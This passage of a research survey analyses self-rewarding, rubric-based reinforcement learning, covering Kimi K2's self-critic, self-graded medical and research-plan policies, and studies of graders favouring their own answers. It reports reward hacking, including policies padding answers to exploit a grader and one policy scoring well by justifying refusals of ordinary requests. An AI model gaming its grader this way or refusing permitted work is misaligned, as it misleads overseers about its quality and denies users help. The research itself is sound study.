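*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a model grading its own answers to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). In the earlier work, a model scored its own answers, and the researchers used the scores to form pairs of better and worse answers. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable without a separate reward model. The model improved at both following instructions and scoring. A follow-up,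 *CREAM* (2024), warned that biases in such scores can accumulate and proposed limiting this by checking how consistent the scores are between rounds. The newer systems use reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs, and they give the grader a rubric.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI used exact checks to reward it on tasks such as maths and coding, and had it judge its own work in creative writing and open-ended question answering (*Kimi K2*, 2025). An actor writes the answers and a critic ranks them. The report calls both K2 but does not say whether they share one set of weights throughout training.

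The critic needed some ability to judge answers before its verdicts were useful. Moonshot therefore included public and in-house preference data in K2's supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Preference data record which of several answers is better.

During reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic compares them two at a time to produce a ranking. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward for that prompt from each answer's reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The report gives no formula for turning the pairwise results into rewards.

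The ranking stays the same if the critic overrates all of K2's answers equally, but changes if the critic favours some of them for reasons unrelated to quality. In a pairwise comparison, the critic can also pick a winner between two equally good answers, and training then reinforces a difference unrelated to quality.

The critic uses several sets of rubrics. The core rubrics describe the qualities Moonshot wants in general: answers should be clear and relevant, keep a conversation flowing, and stay objective, without flattery or remarks about the question itself. The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. They forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and any sentence that explains why the answer is good. The ban on self-justification seems wise, because the Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment earned high scores by arguing that it was right to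 decline ordinary requests. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory. Otherwise the critic may weigh it against its "internal priors", which presumably means the model's own standards for a good answer. Moonshot says the purpose is to let the critic adapt as the policy changes. But because the critic can set a criterion aside, readers can no longer tell from the rubrics what the training rewarded.

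The core rubrics are also vaguer than those in most of the experiments on weak graders. To judge whether an answer fully addresses the user's intent, for example, the critic must work out what a full answer would be. K2's method therefore relies heavily on the critic's ability.

Moonshot keeps training the critic so that its ability to judge the policy's work doesn't fall behind. When the policy practises on tasks with checkable answers, Moonshot also uses its latest attempts to update the critic. An exact check shows which attempts succeeded, so the critic gets reliable feedback on the current policy's writing. Moonshot expects a critic that gets better at recognising sound maths solutions to get better at judging essays too. This is plausible for qualities such as valid reasoning, but less so for humour or tone. Moonshot asserts the benefit in its report but gives no test of it.

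Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may lead the critic to favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics penalize disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and they reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. A separate grader with the same rubrics would have the same bias, but self-grading probably makes it harder to correct. When K2 is confidently wrong, the critic will often miss the error because it has the same gaps in knowledge. K2 could make many such errors, since it answered only 31.0% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

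The report does not isolate the effect of self-grading. It does not compare K2 with a version that had a separate grader or no self-critique reward, or measure self-preference. The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them. The voters had no rubric, so their votes are useful evidence about K2, but they reflect all of its training.

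Ye and colleagues independently tested how well K2 and other models matched physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria, using macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.709, and K2 scored 0.693. The finished K2 is thus a competent grader when the criteria are specific, though the test did not include its own answers or Moonshot's vaguer rubrics.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the approach to coding agents, search agents and tasks with images. It calls the graders generative reward models and uses several alternative rubrics to make the policy less likely to overfit to any one. It does not specify whether these graders are the policy or separate models, though for some visual puzzles the grader was K2, the predecessor of K2.5. DeepSeek was more explicit that DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers.

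### A medical policy that grades itself

Ye and colleagues at Ant Group compared self-grading with grading by a frozen model. They trained a Qwen3-32B policy on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with physician-written rubrics and held out the 1,000 conversations of the HealthBench Hard subset for testing. In the baseline run, a frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-32B graded the answers. In the self-grading runs, the policy graded its own answers with its current weights.

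The grader judged each criterion separately. With 32 prompts per step, four answers to each and an average of 11 criteria, one training step needed about 1,400 verdicts.

GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies. The grading temperature in the table sets how much randomness there is in the grader's choice of words.

| Model | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as grader | 0.446 |
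| Trained with live self-grading, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with live self-grading, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 0.462 |

Grading with the frozen copy accounts for most of the improvement (0.299), and live grading added another 0.040 to 0.054. Each figure appears to come from a single run. In a separate test, temperature made almost no difference to how accurately Qwen3-32B graded, so the gap of 0.014 between the two self-grading runs roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. Live grading's lead over the frozen grader is three to four times that gap, which suggests a real benefit, but repeated runs would provide stronger evidence.

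Ye and colleagues explain the lead as a virtuous cycle in which the model's grading improves as its answers get longer, and better grading produces better rewards. The evidence that grading improved is weak. In the baseline run, the policy's agreement with physicians rose from 0.670 to 0.675 when it reasoned before giving a verdict, and from 0.660 to 0.664 when it did not. Changing the temperature alone moved the untrained model's score by up to 0.003. For the self-grading run, they plot agreement over time and report that it did not decline. Training a model to write better answers evidently did not damage its grading, which is the minimum requirement for live self-grading.

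Answer length is another possible explanation, and a less flattering one. The self-grading policy reached the maximum length of 6,144 tokens sooner than the baseline, and its score kept rising afterwards. HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so a policy that reaches long answers early has more training time to learn what to put in them.

Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to HealthBench Hard an average score of 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. The gap need not reflect self-preference, because Kimi K2, a model from another company, gave the same answers 0.250. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the errors of weaker graders. Training worked despite the inflated scores, presumably because much of the inflation applied equally to all the answers to a prompt.

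The practical attraction of self-grading is that it uses less compute. In the baseline run, which used 32 GPUs for training and another 32 for the grader, grading took up more than half of each step. Self-grading used half as many GPUs and shortened each step by 35% early in training and 25% late. A self-graded step therefore used about a third as much total GPU time as a baseline step early on, and 37% as much near the end. Ye and colleagues caution that the savings depend heavily on the software.

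They also trained Qwen3-8B, which starts out as a worse grader, with a macro-F1 of 0.627, so they added 1,000 of GPT-4.1's grading decisions to the training data and rewarded the model for reproducing them. The added data raised the 8B policy's score on HealthBench Hard modestly, from 0.354 with self-grading alone to 0.380. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the judge here was Qwen3-32B, which is more lenient than GPT-4.1. The 8B model's training broke down after roughly 600 steps because the model began to repeat itself.

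The same addition lowered the 32B policy's score. Ye and colleagues suspect that the larger model already graded well enough to train itself, and that learning to match GPT-4.1 interfered with learning to answer.

### What a higher rubric score can show

GPT-4.1 took no part in the self-grading, so the policy's higher scores cannot come only from exploiting its own grader's mistakes, unless GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes. But GPT-4.1 also used a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy improved when graded with a rubric, while judges without one preferred the untrained model. Ye and colleagues report no comparison without a rubric.

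Their own breakdown suggests a similar trade-off. The policy's answers became more complete and took better account of the context, but they also became less concise, less clear and harder to read. The decline showed up because HealthBench has some criteria for communication, but these were too small a part of the total to stop the overall score from more than tripling.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also less impressive than it looks, because the self-graded policy was trained on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark, with rubrics in the same style as those in the test. When Ye and colleagues used 4,000 synthetic conversations instead, the policy still improved, but it fell short of the frozen-grader baseline trained on the physicians' data. The experiment shows that a model can learn to meet more of the physicians' criteria on new prompts using only its own verdicts, but it doesn't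 show whether doctors or patients would prefer the new answers.

### Research plans judged by experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did ask experts, though about research plans rather than medical advice. Their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was given a research goal and had to write a plan to achieve it. A frozen copy of the model from before training graded the plans.

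The rubrics came from published papers. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and extracted a goal, a reference plan and a list of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 then selected the best example from each paper and cut its list to ten criteria. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Its rubric required the plan to compare successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising. The source paper had already shown this to be useful, and the grader could check for it without having to come up with the idea.

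The grader and the policy had the same ability, but the grader had the rubric and the reference plan, while the policy had only the goal. The model graded itself in the sense that its own verdicts set the reward, but the standard came from two other models and thousands of papers.

Goel and colleagues had found that models small enough to run on their own hardware graded too leniently, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before judging it. The grader also checked the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it overlooked a flaw or wasted effort. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of these guidelines. To stop the policy from padding its plans, they deducted one point, the highest possible rubric score, from any plan longer than 750 words.

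For 100 new goals, 25 experts compared plans from the model trained on machine-learning goals with plans from the untrained model. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes for it.

| Question for the experts | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
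| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained policy 31 times and the untrained one twice. The improvement was consistent but modest, with the average rating rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts' judgments are considerably better evidence than a rubric score, because they judged how useful a plan would be to a graduate student and could penalize faults that no criterion mentioned.

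They did find such faults in the trained policy's plans, which were more complicated and somewhat less clear. Because of the word limit, the policy's tendency to include more may have led it to put more steps into the same space instead of writing longer plans.

For medical research and for new preprints in other sciences, a jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded with rubrics in place of the experts. The relative improvement is 12% to 22% in the paper's abstract but 10% to 15% in its results section. On the machine-learning plans, the jury's majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus, which is better than chance but too low to trust the jury on a single plan. Averages over hundreds of plans are more reliable, provided the jury's mistakes do not favour one of the models.

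### When the self-grader stopped being useful

Claude Sonnet 4 also graded plans at intervals during training. The policy's score from its own frozen copy rose throughout, and Claude's score rose with it until about step 120, when the two diverged. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the frozen copy to score them too highly. They used the policy from step 100 for their main results, including the comparison by experts.

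The other problem concerned cost and effort. The self-grader rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, but Claude rated them as less efficient, and the experts' low feasibility ratings support Claude's ratings. The frozen copy was given the guideline but could not apply it properly.

The 70% figure comes from a policy that graded its own answers, but the researchers used a stronger model to decide when to stop training it. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts for this, because no stronger model would be available.

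Their preliminary experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, compare self-grading with grading by a larger model. The scores are the share of criteria met on validation goals, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training of the 4B policy | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Self-grading by a 4B copy, 100 steps | 21.7% |
| Self-grading without the reference plan, 100 steps | 20.0% |
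| 30B grader, 200 steps | 23.3% |
| 30B grader, 200 steps, no drift penalty | 29.7% |

All the reinforcement learning runs except the last used a drift penalty. Self-grading achieved most of the improvement that the 30B grader did, in half as many steps. Because the runs differ in length, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 1.6-point gap is due to the better grader. Removing the drift penalty made a much larger difference than changing the grader. It also removed a safeguard against reward hacking, though Goel and colleagues inspected the plans and noticed no sign of it.

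Imitation did badly in both studies. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's reference answers, the model's score on the hard prompts fell from 0.199 to almost zero, as judged by Kimi K2. Training on good examples alone was therefore no substitute for a reward, even one based on the model's own verdicts.

Goel and colleagues think their training draws out planning ability the model already had. That would explain how a grader no better than the policy can help. The untrained policy sometimes writes a good plan, the grader uses the rubric to identify it, and training makes such plans more common. If so, self-grading should help less when the policy never produces a good answer by itself.

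### Live, frozen and refined graders

A frozen grader applies the same standard throughout training, so a developer can compare scores from different steps. But the policy can keep exploiting any grading mistake it finds, as may have happened after step 120 in the research-plan experiment. Freezing the grader also requires running a second model of the policy's size.

A live grader shares the policy's weights, so every update that changes the answers may also change the verdicts. Basic GRPO gives the model no direct incentive to grade itself generously, because it adjusts the probability of the words in the answers and treats the verdicts as fixed numbers. Generous grading could still develop as a side effect, and if every answer to a prompt got full marks, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

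Training curves are harder to interpret with a live grader, because a rising reward may mean either that the answers are improving or that the grader is becoming more lenient. For this reason, Ye and colleagues did not compare rewards between their live and frozen runs. A developer can tell which is happening by having a frozen copy of the grader regrade a sample of answers from different training steps. This check would not detect errors the grader made from the start, since the frozen copy would make them too.

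In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the live grader did better on one model and one benchmark. Goel and colleagues did not test a live grader, so their study does not show whether a grader that kept learning would have detected the superfluous detail or learned to reward it.

Developers can also train the grader to grade. Moonshot does this with exact checks, and Ye and colleagues did it with GPT-4.1's verdicts. Training only on those verdicts raised agreement with physicians from 0.627 to 0.651 for the 8B model and from 0.670 to 0.684 for the 32B model, much larger changes than the 0.005 that came with training on answers. Yet adding the same data to self-grading made the 32B policy worse, so a more accurate grader did not guarantee a better policy. Huang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a maths grader made it more accurate but also easier to exploit.

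The source of the feedback probably matters, because a grader that learns from another model's verdicts can pick up that model's mistakes, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Exact checks avoid this problem, but they are available only for tasks that don't need a rubric grader.

The rubric may well matter more than which version of the model applies it. With the 30B grader and no drift penalty, Goel and colleagues' 4B policy met 29.7% of the criteria. The share fell to 20.9% when the grader had only the general guidelines, and to 19.8% when it had only the goal-specific criteria. Both drops are several times larger than the difference from switching between the 4B and 30B graders.

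*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) goes a step further and has the policy write a rubric as well as the answer. The reward is

R = α × R_gold + β × R_self + γ × R_fmt

where R_gold is the answer's score on a reference rubric, R_self is its score on the policy's own rubric, and R_fmt rewards the correct format. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. If α is zero, no outside standard remains, and the policy can earn R_self by writing criteria that almost any answer would meet.

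A positive α does not fully remove the incentive to write a trivial rubric. Because the scores are added, a policy that writes a good answer and a trivial rubric still earns both scores. The incentive to write a demanding rubric is only indirect. The policy writes its rubric before its answer, so useful criteria may lead to a better answer and a higher R_gold. *Think-with-Rubrics* treats this as an assumption to test, and includes a measure to discourage rubrics with only a few trivial criteria.

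## Self-preference in grading

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers, or those of models from its family, higher than their quality warrants. A policy that grades its own answers may therefore favour them because they are its own. High scores alone don't prove self-preference, because the answers may deserve them or the grader may be lenient with all answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in graders that judge one yes-or-no criterion at a time, as many rubric graders do in training. They counted only criteria that an answer fails, which keeps deserved credit out of the measure. To allow for leniency, they compared how a grader treats its own failures with how it treats failures by models from other families:

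ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the grader passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the grader is.

### Criteria that a program can check

Twelve models wrote answers, and each then graded the answers of all twelve. On two of the three benchmarks, a program supplied the correct verdicts. One of those benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where each criterion was that the code passes a particular test. The table shows seven of the twelve graders.

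| Grader | Accuracy over all verdicts | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
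| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Six of the twelve graders were at least 50% more likely to pass a failed test when the code was their own. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader but also the most biased toward its own code. Its code failed only 337 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of them hardly affected its overall accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was very lenient but showed no self-preference.

The ratio can be misleading for comparing graders because it is very sensitive to how strictly a grader scores other models' code. For example, GPT-OSS-120B has a much higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick, but Maverick's extra leniency towards its own code is slightly larger in percentage points (20 versus 17).

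GPT-5 may pass its own faulty code more often because it writes better code, so its remaining mistakes are subtler and harder for any grader to notice. To test this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that GPT-5 and one other capable model had both failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and about 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. The intervals for these ratios are wide because each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, but both are well above 1. However, two programs that fail the same test may still differ in how obvious the fault is. GPT-5 may also have misread a problem the same way when writing and when grading, which would be a shared error rather than favouritism.

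The effect was much weaker on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrongly passed criteria out of 32. Making GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer did not reduce the ratio.

On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when graders compared two answers, as Kimi K2's critic does, than when they judged an answer one criterion at a time.

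### Medical criteria and grading by committee

No program can check the answers on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria that its own answers failed and 5.4% of those that unrelated models' answers failed, a ratio of 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick made this error less often on its own answers than on those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71.

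They also calculated how far each grader's scores for each model differed from the reference, after subtracting the grader's average difference. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Errors of this size can change a ranking, but these were the two largest. Five of the twelve graders scored themselves slightly too low by this measure.

The reference probably hides some of the bias, because the five voting models include models from every grader's family. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 when its own family was left out of the vote.

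Self-preference varied with the kind of criterion. A statistical model of the HealthBench verdicts estimated how much each property of a criterion increased the odds of undeserved credit specifically for the grader's own answers. The odds roughly doubled for criteria about emergency referrals and global health, and rose about sixfold for criteria about communication, though the last estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38 times. Criteria that describe a fault the answer should avoid raised the odds by only 8%, and criteria about following instructions showed no increase.

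Letting several models vote partly helped. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

### How much of the effect is self-preference?

Researchers disagree about how much apparent self-preference remains after accounting for answer quality and the difficulty of grading. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, coding and general knowledge tasks with known right answers. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately. When exactly one of two maths answers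 was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time.

When Qwen2.5-72B's own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. A policy grading itself would therefore be least reliable on the problems where it most needs correcting.

The 86% need not reflect favouritism, however. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The better answer it competed against stayed the same. They define self-preference as

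probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. That result comes from only 20 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, the difference was slightly negative.

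Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, so the choice of substitute does not seem to explain the reduction.

The control is more useful for identifying the cause of the errors than for measuring the damage they do. Crediting a wrong answer misleads training just as much whether the grader misjudges the answer or favours it. But the remedy is different, because an unrelated grader that is equally weak on the same questions would make many of the same mistakes.

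GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench suggest that some models have a larger bias than this average implies. Most of the effect remained in the comparison on tests that both models fail, which resembles the control used by Roytburg and colleagues. The two studies used different models and grading formats, so the 89.6% should not be applied to rubric grading as a general discount.

Because open-ended tasks have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) establishes quality with gold judgments, which are verdicts from models that are not being tested. It reports less self-preference in larger models, whereas Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more biased when wrong. Both findings could be true, since a larger model has fewer inferior answers to overrate and its total bias can therefore fall even if it overrates each one more.

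Another approach is to compare only answers of about equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with the matched ones, in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three showed no notable preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time.

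The baseline they subtracted, computed from pairs of answers by other models, does not appear to remove general preferences for length or style, although they say it does. It counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the rate at which the grader chooses consistently, whatever style the grader prefers. A model that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. This matters less for training than it might seem, because a grader's style preferences can affect the policy whether or not they count as self-preference.

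### Recognition or familiarity

An early explanation was that models favour their own answers because they recognise them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested this with summaries. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples made models much better at identifying their own text, and across versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with this ability.

Later evidence has weakened the explanation. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. Most rarely said yes when asked whether a text was their own. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

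The direction of causation is also unclear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best. In that case, measured self-recognition and self-preference would be correlated even if the models did not recognise their own answers.

The same doubt applies to the most supportive recent result, in which Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether each answer was their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for a model's own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition could explain this difference, but a model might also claim code because the code looks right to it.

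*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed instead that graders favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write, and that their own answers are only the clearest example. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found evidence for this explanation across four model families. No grader saw its own answers, but a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a grader of that family than from graders of other families.

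Awuni and colleagues separated self-preference from answer quality by keeping the model family that wrote the answer fixed and changing the grader. Comparing how one grader treated different families would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi, a weaker family, look unbiased. With their correction, they measured a self-preference of 7.6 points for both.

On average, a grader assigned the words in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned those in other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though the analysis is correlational. Pombal and colleagues also found some self-preference on code and medical answers even among the texts that were most predictable to the graders, so familiarity probably explains only part of self-preference.

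Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. Graders then scored the selections. When the graders were not told who had made each selection, their average self-preference was 0.003 on a seven-point scale. This figure adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excludes two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores.

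Chae and colleagues found that telling a grader that a selection was its own, instead of another model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the claim was true. The grader showed no such bias when it was not told who the author was, so a developer can avoid this particular effect by leaving authorship out of the grading prompt.

### Which biases cancel during training

All these studies compare how a grader judges its own answers with how it judges others' answers. In GRPO, the policy writes every answer in a group, so a self-grading policy has no other model's answers to mark down. The advantage formula shows which kinds of bias can still affect training. The argument below is derived from that formula, not from experiments.

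Let the reward for answer i be

rᵢ = qᵢ + b + h × sᵢ

Here qᵢ is the score the answer deserves, and b is a bonus the grader gives to everything the policy writes. The number sᵢ measures how closely the answer follows the grader's habitual style, and h is the size of the bonus for that style. Subtracting the group mean gives

rᵢ − mean(r) = (qᵢ − mean(q)) + h × (sᵢ − mean(s))

The equal bonus b cancels, as does any error that shifts all of a group's scores equally. The style bonus remains unless all the answers in the group follow the style equally.

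The cancellation also fails if scores have a maximum. In the table, four answers deserve 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Bias | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Every answer gains 0.2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| The last answer gains 0.3 for its style | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | +1.51, −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 |
| Every answer gains 0.5, with a maximum of 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
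| Every answer gains 0.7, with a maximum of 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no signal |

With the style bonus, training reinforces the worst answer and makes two better ones less likely. If the bonus is 0.5 and scores are capped at 1, the best answer gets the same score as the two average ones. Scores from Xie and colleagues' 8B probe also bunched near the maximum late in training.

Yes-or-no criteria complicate the idea of an equal bonus, because an answer can't gain anything on a criterion it already meets. Suppose the grader credits every criterion that an answer meets and also passes each failed one with probability f. An answer that deserves q then scores, on average,

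q + f(1 − q) = f + (1 − f)q

The first term, f, is the same for every answer and cancels. The factor (1 − f) shrinks the differences between answers. If f were 38%, as for GPT-5 grading its own code, a deserved gap of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.25. At 1.9%, its rate when grading unrelated models, the gap would be 0.39. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps again, but it also enlarges the random variation that comes from which failed criteria the grader happens to pass. If the grader is equally lenient towards all of the policy's answers, its leniency should therefore act like other random errors and mostly slow learning.

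A ratio like that of Pombal and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to harm in training. A grader with a high ratio may be equally generous to all the policy's answers, and one with a ratio of 1 may still strongly prefer one style. It would be more useful to know how the undeserved credit varies among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

Self-preference seems to vary with answer length. When Pombal and colleagues sorted each grader's own code by length, the average self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. On medical answers, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. If the same pattern held among answers to a single prompt, training would favour longer answers. But these were answers to different prompts, and long programs may be harder to grade.

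Familiarity could have a similar effect. If a self-grader gives higher scores to text it assigns high probability, the policy's most typical answers get extra reward, and training makes them even more typical. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), which uses another model's probabilities as the reward, argues that a verifier from the policy's own family can only re-weight answers the policy is already likely to produce.

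*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) gives an example of a policy that rewards its answers for matching its most common answer, instead of grading them with a rubric. If 50% of its answers to a question share the same mistake and 30% are right, the policy rewards the mistaken answers and rejects the right ones, so 80% of the rewards are wrong. The more confident the policy is in its mistake, the more strongly training reinforces that mistake.

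### Evidence from training

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing the uneven bonus. Kim and Choi used GRPO, with groups of eight answers, to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B to write lists of made-up syllables or numbers. Each policy's starting model served as its grader. The reward was how probable the list was under the grader, so the experiment used no rubric or other standard of quality.

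In each run, the grader preferred a particular animal, either because it had been fine-tuned to or because it was told that it loved, for example, elephants. Each run had a counterpart in which the grader preferred a different animal. The policy never saw the grader's instructions, and its lists could not contain either animal's name. The experiment measured which of the two names the policy gave a higher probability after 80 steps when answering questions about preferences.

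The policy shifted detectably towards its grader's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of policy, task, animals and method of instruction. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and few changed which animal the policy chose in its written answers.

In two of these combinations, Kim and Choi also scored every list with both graders and removed only the difference between their scores. This difference made up a few per cent of the variation in reward, but without it the policy no longer picked up the preference. In another pair, they replaced each group's scores with ranks, and the effect on the policy did not detectably change. Both results fit the derivation, in which a preference affects the policy through the differences it creates among answers in a group.

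A much larger part of the reward was unrelated to animals. The grader was a copy of the starting policy, so its scores correlated with the policy's own probabilities at 0.98 or higher, and training pushed the policy towards its most typical outputs. This is an extreme form of the familiarity effect, because probability was the whole reward. With a rubric grader, familiarity would presumably affect the reward only through grading mistakes.

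Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the animal preference in any combination where the grader came from the other model family. They also detected none with 8-billion-parameter graders, even from the policy's own family. These graders did have the preference, but it led them to favour different lists. A grader's subtle habits may therefore affect a copy of itself more than a related model.

Using a grader from another model family removes self-preference by definition, but the grader can still pass on more obvious stylistic preferences to the policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen policy with different graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer answers than the Qwen graders did, and more of the trained policy's answers reached the length limit.

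*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, raises the concern that its Qwen grader might reward a Qwen policy for Qwen-like phrasing. To check this, it also scores the finished policy's answers with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measures how well the two graders agree. Agreement would show that the policy's quality is not just an artifact of grading with Qwen, but not what the policy would have learned from a different grader.

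None of these experiments isolates self-preference in rubric-graded training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but leave testing this to future work. A direct test would train the same policy twice with the same rubrics, once graded by a copy of itself and once by an unrelated model that grades the policy's answers equally accurately. An independent reference judge would then be used to compare the results. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues trained a policy with an unrelated grader.

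## Errors that policy and grader share

A grader can reward a policy's mistake without favouring the policy if the grader would make the same mistake itself and so finds the wrong answer plausible. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used distinguishes these shared errors from self-preference, because a grader that shares an error still accepts the wrong answer when another model gives it.

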